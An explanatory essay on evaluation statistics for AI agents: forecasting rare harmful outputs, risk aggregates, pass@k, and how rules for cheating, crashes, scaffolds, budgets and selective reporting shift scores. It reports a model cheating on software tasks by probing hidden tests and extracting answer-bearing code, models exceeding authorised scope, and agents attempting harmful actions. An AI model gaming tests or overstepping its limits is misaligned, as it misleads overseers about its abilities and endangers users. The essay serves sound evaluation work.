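Jones and colleagues extrapolate to many more queries of the same kind, rather than to more attempts at the same tasks. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows a particular unwanted behaviour. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and fits a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the fraction of queries with a probability of at least p. Suppose the top 1% of queries have a probability of at least 0.001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. The base-10 logarithm of the threshold has then shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2. If it shrinks by another third each time the fraction falls by a factor of ten, the threshold is 0.046 for the top 0.01% and 0.13 for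 the top 0.001%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore be used to predict that a deployment of 100,000 will include a query that elicits the behaviour about one time in eight.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for harmful information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

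The direction of the errors matters too, since an underestimate gives false reassurance. The tail method gave underestimates 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The tail method also did better in a second experiment, which tested whether different standing instructions made a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and the bell curve's by 0.12.

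This approach largely avoids the limit that Singh and Singh describe, because in most of the experiments Jones and colleagues calculated the model's probability of producing a specific text directly instead of counting how often it appeared. They could measure a probability of one in a million without a million samples. The method does assume that the highest probabilities continue along the same line beyond the test set, and that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and note that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model.

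The method is also harder to use for agents. Whether an agent deletes a database depends on many responses and on what the environment returns, so evaluators have to run the agent repeatedly to estimate each probability. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, the team needed at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. A large developer can afford to generate a million short responses, but not to run a million agent trials that last several hours each.

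A model of the agent's individual steps can hide the same lack of data. The Markov chain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one imaginary move from each ordinary state to failure, so that unseen moves don't get a probability of zero. Suppose 1,000 trials have no failures and make ten moves each, spread evenly over five states. Each state then has 2,000 real moves and an estimated failure probability of 1/2,007 per move, or about 0.5% per trial. This estimate comes entirely from the five imaginary failures, and it is higher than the 0.3% upper limit from the zero-event bound.

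### Choosing an aggregate for the decision

Jones and colleagues define three measures of deployment risk, which can give very different impressions of the same model. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one unwanted response when the model answers each query once:

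aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

If 10,000 queries each have a 0.0001 probability of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is only 0.0001 and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, but the aggregate risk is 0.63. The aggregate risk would be the same if one query had a probability of 0.63 and the other 9,999 had no risk. A developer could then remove the risk by blocking that one query, whereas in the first case no query stands out.

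Estimating the risk of a harmful failure starts with its average probability per use in realistic conditions, which an operator can use to calculate the expected number of failures. When a single failure would be unacceptable, the chance of at least one failure is more useful. The worst-query risk shows what could happen if someone finds the most dangerous request and repeats it.

The average also needs weights if the failures differ in severity. Suppose one agent causes a $100 loss in 1% of uses and another causes a $1 million loss in 0.01%. The first fails 100 times as often, but its expected loss is $1 per use, compared with $100 for the second. Even after 1,000 clean trials, a failure that would cost $10 million could have an expected cost of up to $30,000 per use. Testing for severe failures may therefore require far more trials than testing for minor ones.

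Severity weights depend on judgment, especially for near misses. AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions, so a score based on outcomes would be close to zero. A score based on what the agents attempted would be much higher. AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The score based on attempts is the better guide to future risk, because the next maintainer might approve the code. But a rule based only on the worst imaginable outcome would reject every agent, so the decision still requires an estimate of how often such attempts occur.

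For a dangerous capability, pass@k is more relevant than the success rate on a single try, because an attacker can discard failed attempts and keep the one that works. The value of k should reflect how many attempts an attacker could make before someone detects and stops them. Evaluators of safeguards call the same calculation *attack success rate at k*, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts gets past the safeguards. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding on every request, the reported rate would be 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Readers therefore can't interpret a rate without knowing k, and a curve over several values of k lets them choose the value that fits the attacker they have in mind.

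## How counting and reporting rules change the score

Every rate so far depends on choices the evaluator makes before applying a formula: which attempts count, how to score one that crashed or cheated, how much the agent may spend, which scaffold it runs in, and which of several results to publish. Careful evaluators make these choices differently, so their scores for the same model can differ greatly.

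### Cheating as a failure, as a success, or left out

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and got three different 50% time horizons from the same trials:

| Trials in which the model cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Dropped | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | – |

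METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

An invented example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose an agent makes 20 trials at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 9, fails honestly in 4, and gets past the grader by cheating in 7. Its success rate is 9/20 = 45% if cheating is a failure, 9/13 = 69% if the evaluator drops those trials, and 16/20 = 80% if cheating is a success. On a logistic curve, a success rate of p on tasks of length t implies a 50% horizon of

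h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

With β = 0.6, the three rates give horizons of 11, 62 and 161 hours. Seven trials change the horizon 14-fold because the curve is so flat that a modest change in the success rate moves its midpoint a long way.

None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the values of 71 and 270 hours both come from extending the curve past the data. Dropping trials also left METR with no results for several long tasks that would have shown where the success rate falls to 50%. That is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly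 beyond the best existing models.

Each rule makes an assumption about how the agent would have done if it had worked honestly. Counting the seven trials as failures assumes that it would have failed them all, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. If the evaluator detected all the cheating, the honest success rate in the example must be between 45% and 80%. Dropping the trials assumes that the agent would have succeeded in them as often as in the others. That is probably too generous, because an agent is likely to cheat more on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting the trials as failures is right for someone who needs the work done, because finding the answer key doesn't produce a working program.

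When an agent reaches an answer through a loophole, closing the loophole and rerunning the trial avoids having to guess whether the agent would have succeeded without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's system card describes both rerunning trials and marking answers wrong without a rerun on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. In the single-agent test, an improved check found three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent test, the check found 11 such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

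### Crashes and time limits

An agent that succeeds in 60 of 100 trials, fails in 30 and crashes in 10 has a success rate of 60% if crashes count as failures and 67% if they are left out. Leaving them out can inflate the success rate even when a server caused the crashes, because a fault that strikes at random times is more likely to hit a long trial, and failed trials are often the long ones.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60%, its successes take one hour and its failures take four, and the server has a 5% chance of crashing in any hour. Then 95% of the trials that would succeed finish before a crash, compared with only 81% of those that would fail. The success rate among finished trials is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.33) = 64%. Repeating each crashed trial until one finishes gives the same 64%, because the reruns that would fail are also more likely to crash. Counting crashes as failures gives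 57%. An evaluator who reports both figures and the number of crashes shows readers how much the rule for crashes changes the score.

Some evaluators count technical faults as failures, and others exclude them. Li and colleagues counted them as failures on Thinkingbox. Zhao excluded METR's crashed trials, then repeated the analysis with them included. For the older release, including them reduced the number of frontier models with evidence of a rising hazard from five of five to four of five.

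A time or spending limit is different because it is part of the test. An agent that needs five hours fails a four-hour test, and the score describes that agent under that limit. Timeouts caused by an overloaded provider are harder to classify. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, may leave out a model's result at a given reasoning effort if retries don't resolve such timeouts, and it promises to disclose the omission. These timeouts are more common at high effort, so high-effort results are more likely to be missing.

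### One model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 puts agents into unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline, so it isn't a simple share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for two scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
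|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it uses *compaction*, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

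OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI sells the service whose settings it recommends, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its finding.

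The most widely shared scores mixed the two scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol and acknowledges that TNW had printed it too. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but comparing 7.8% with 99.9% credits the new model with gains that came from the scaffold.

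The better scaffold depends on the purpose. A shared scaffold keeps developers from scoring higher through better surrounding software, but it disadvantages models whose training relied on features it lacks. A developer's own scaffold is closer to what customers get, but the score then can't be credited to the model alone. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score.

Each headline figure is also the best of six settings, and the best setting differs between the two columns. At maximum effort, the scores are 98.6% and 62.7%. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so readers can't tell whether high effort (99.9%) is better than maximum effort (98.6%), or why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. The budget is also unclear, because ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000 but all twelve listed costs are higher.

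### Budgets, retries and the cost of a success

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

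Astra also solved a third conjecture in the same run, but at a cost of $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran on to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and left out the $405 solution. The two solutions that counted cost $218 and $247, so a $200 limit would have reduced the score to zero if the model had worked in the same way. The correction isn't perfect, because the model was shown the wrong remaining budget.

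According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved 5 of the 68 at least once when the organisation added further attempts with larger budgets and different settings:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

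The conjectures had different numbers of attempts under different conditions, so the 5 of 68 is not a pass@k for any k, and Epoch AI keeps 3% as Astra's score. The extra attempts are still useful evidence. A result of 2 against 0 in a single run could easily be luck (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.5), but Astra's ten successes in ten attempts at conjectures 74 and 126 make luck a much less likely explanation there.

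A third count includes solutions by people and AI systems anywhere. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, reports that they had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The page keeps them separate from its own results because the number of attempts they took isn't publicly known.

The *cost per success* is the total spent on all trials divided by the number of successes. It can also be written as

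average cost of a success + average cost of a failure × (failures/successes).

If each failure in Astra's run is counted at the $300 limit, the cost per solution is $232.50 + $300 × 66/2, or about $10,100. Adamczewski and Bloom give roughly $10,000. Under the limits that actually applied, the run cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, or about $12,000 each.

Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all of Astra's attempts, mostly on ones that failed. The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 in total, an average of $326 each. Reporting only the cost of successful attempts would leave out 98% of the spending. Dividing the full amount by the five conjectures solved gives a cost of at least $44,000 per conjecture.

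That is more than the $10,000 from the benchmark run because most of the extra money was spent on conjectures that Astra never solved. It made 172 attempts at 56 of them without a success. The $10,000 is the average cost per solution of going through a list like this one once, not the price of solving any particular conjecture. Number 74 cost $159 per success, and for most of the others nobody knows whether any amount would be enough. The average is also very uncertain because it is based on only two successes. The exact 95% interval for a success rate of 2 in 68 is 0.36% to 10.2%, which at $300 per attempt corresponds to about $2,900 to $84,000 per success.

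### Publishing the best result

Suppose a developer runs a benchmark five times and publishes the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points, publishing the best run adds an average of 1.7 points.

| Number of runs | Expected height of the best run above the mean | With a standard deviation of 1.5 points |
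|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points |

If the developer runs a competitor's agent only once, two identical agents will appear to differ by 1.7 points on average. The developer can fix this by reporting the mean of the five runs, which needs no extra data and is more precise than any single run.

Choosing the best of several prompts or scaffolds is more complicated, since some really are better. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true scores and σ the noise in one run. Of the best one's apparent lead over the average, the share that is real is, on average,

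τ²/(τ² + σ²).

With 20 prompts, τ = 1 point and σ = 1.5 points, the winner will appear to be 3.4 points above the average, but only 1.0 point of that is real. The developer should still use the winning prompt, but the published score should come from new trials, preferably on tasks that weren't used to choose the prompt. New trials on the same tasks remove the effect of luck in the original trials, but not the advantage of a prompt that happens to suit those tasks.

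The gains are larger when a developer chooses which part of the benchmark to report after seeing the results. If an agent succeeds half the time on each of 100 tasks, divided into four subjects of 25, one trial per task gives each subject's score a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the four scores will average about 60%, and a report could present that subject as the agent's special strength.

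Choosing which effort level to report can also raise a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a correction saying that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". A user who chose the highest level would therefore not get the best result. Anthropic states the level it used, which at least allows others to repeat the test.

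Someone may also publish only the favourable evaluations. ARC Prize's policy bars its funders from delaying or withholding results. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had weaker protection because OpenAI had to approve the post and, METR notes, could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR adds that OpenAI's review was informally limited to confidential material and didn't change METR's conclusions.

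### Dropping tasks because of their results

Evaluators sometimes remove tasks that every agent or no agent solves, because such tasks don't help rank the agents. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. Every agent always solves three of them, and no agent ever solves another four. On each of the remaining three, agent X succeeds with probability 0.5 and agent Y with probability 0.3.

| | All ten tasks | The three tasks that remain |
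|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, agent X | 45% | 50% |
| Pass@1, agent Y | 39% | 30% |
| Pass^2, agent X | 37.5% | 25% |

X stays ahead of Y, but its lead grows from 6 points to 20. X also looks much less consistent, because the filter removed exactly the tasks on which trials always agree. After a first success, X's second trial succeeds 83% of the time (0.375/0.45) on the full benchmark but only 50% of the time on the filtered one.

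Zhao shows that dropping the tasks that all or no models solved can change a conclusion. In an artificial example, an agent's risk of failure stayed constant during each task, so the true value of 1/k was 1. Dropping those tasks raised the estimate to 1.69, which would suggest that the risk falls as a task goes on. In simulations based on METR's data, the same filter raised the estimates by 0.15 to 0.32. Without the filter, they were off by no more than about 0.02.

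A filtered score also depends on which other agents took part. If a new agent solves a task that no other agent had solved, the task returns to the benchmark and every older agent's score falls.

Removing faulty tasks is different because the fault exists whichever models are tested. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from another benchmark of unsolved mathematics because the programs that checked the answers couldn't reliably recognise a correct solution. A score of zero for every agent is a good reason to inspect a task, but whether the task stays should depend on what the inspection finds.

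### What developers publish

R&D World (2026) compiled results for several leading models from their developers' documents. It gives each result as a percentage, without the number of trials or an error bar. On BrowseComp, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% with a single agent and 93.3% with several, while Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84.3% and 88.5%. Opus 4.8 with several agents scores slightly higher than Mythos 5 with one. GPT-5.5 has only one listed score, 84.4%.

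Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be noise. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scores 95.5% and Fable 5 scores 95.0%, a gap of two or three tasks out of 500. An agent with a 95% success rate can have a standard deviation of up to 1.0 point between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% and Opus 4.8 scores 82.7%, but the GPT-5.5 score comes from OpenAI's own Codex scaffold.

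Launch announcements may also place different measures side by side. In his notes on GPT-6 Astra, the software developer Simon Willison lists a score of 99.2% on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does. That score is the share of tasks solved within four attempts. If the attempts were independent, pass@1 could be between 70% and 99.2%. The lower figure applies if all tasks are equally hard for the model, because 1 − 0.30⁴ is 99.2%. In that case, the model would succeed in all four attempts on only 24% of tasks.

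OpenAI's launch post for Astra also reports a zero. A new test measures how often a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI says Astra did so 0% of the time. If the test had only 100 independent cases, a true rate of 3% would still be plausible for Astra, so interpreting the result requires the number of cases as well as the percentage.

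Adamczewski and Bloom list five failings to check such reports for. Four come from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: reporting successes without failures, undisclosed attempts and costs, an unknown amount of human help, and solutions that may already exist in the training data. They add a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models on the same problems. Ordinary benchmark tables avoid the first failing because the list of tasks is fixed, and they compare models, but they are weaker at disclosing attempts and costs, as the BrowseComp entries show. The five failings don't include variation between trials, which *FrontierMath Erdős* measures only through its unsystematic extra attempts. Epoch AI's web page adds error bars of one standard error, which is about two percentage points for Astra's 3%. For the four models that scored zero, the usual formula gives a standard error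 of zero, although a true success rate of 4% would still be plausible.

Rules can differ even within one organisation. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark of open problems on which each model gets four runs per problem, and a problem counts as solved once a mathematician confirms a solution. A model could score higher under this rule than under the single-attempt rule of *FrontierMath Erdős* without being better at mathematics.

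### A report for one invented agent

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on 100 unrelated office tasks, with five trials each. It succeeds five times on 40 tasks, four times on 12, three times on 8, twice on 6, once on 9 and never on 25. That makes 293 successes in 500 trials. A full report could fit into one table:

| Item | Result | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One model version, scaffold and effort level, fixed in advance; prompts tuned on 30 other tasks | Choosing the setup after seeing the results |
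| Tasks | All 100 | Removing tasks because of their results |
| Trials | 5 per task, each from a fresh start | Picking a lucky run; help from files left by earlier trials |
| Limits | $10 and 4 hours per trial; the 15 trials that reached a limit count as failures | Comparing agents that had different budgets |
| Crashes | 6 trials, each repeated once; pass@1 is 57.8% if they count as failures | Passing off failures as technical faults |
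| Cheating | 8 trials, counted as failures; pass@1 is 60.2% if they count as successes | Rewarding exploits; hiding how much the rule matters |
| Pass@1 | 58.6% (95% interval: 50% to 67% for similar tasks, 56% to 61% for these tasks) | Mistaking luck for a real difference |
| Pass@5 | 75% (66% to 84%) | Writing off tasks that the agent can sometimes do |
| Pass^5 | 40% (30% to 50%) | Relying on an agent that succeeds only sometimes |
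| Cost | $1,200 for all trials, or $4.10 per success | Leaving out the cost of failures |

The two intervals for pass@1 use standard errors of 4.2 points for similar tasks and 1.3 points for these tasks. The two lines on crashes and cheating show that no reasonable treatment of those 14 trials would change the result by more than about two points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, readers would have seen from the same two lines that the counting rule mattered more than anything else in the report.

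Without these lines, the evaluator could have published several higher scores from the same 500 trials. The best of the five runs would probably have scored around 62%. Counting every task the agent solved at least once gives 75%, and dropping the 25 tasks it never solved raises the success rate to 78%. If the successful trials averaged $1.60 each, the evaluator could also have reported that cost instead of $4.10.
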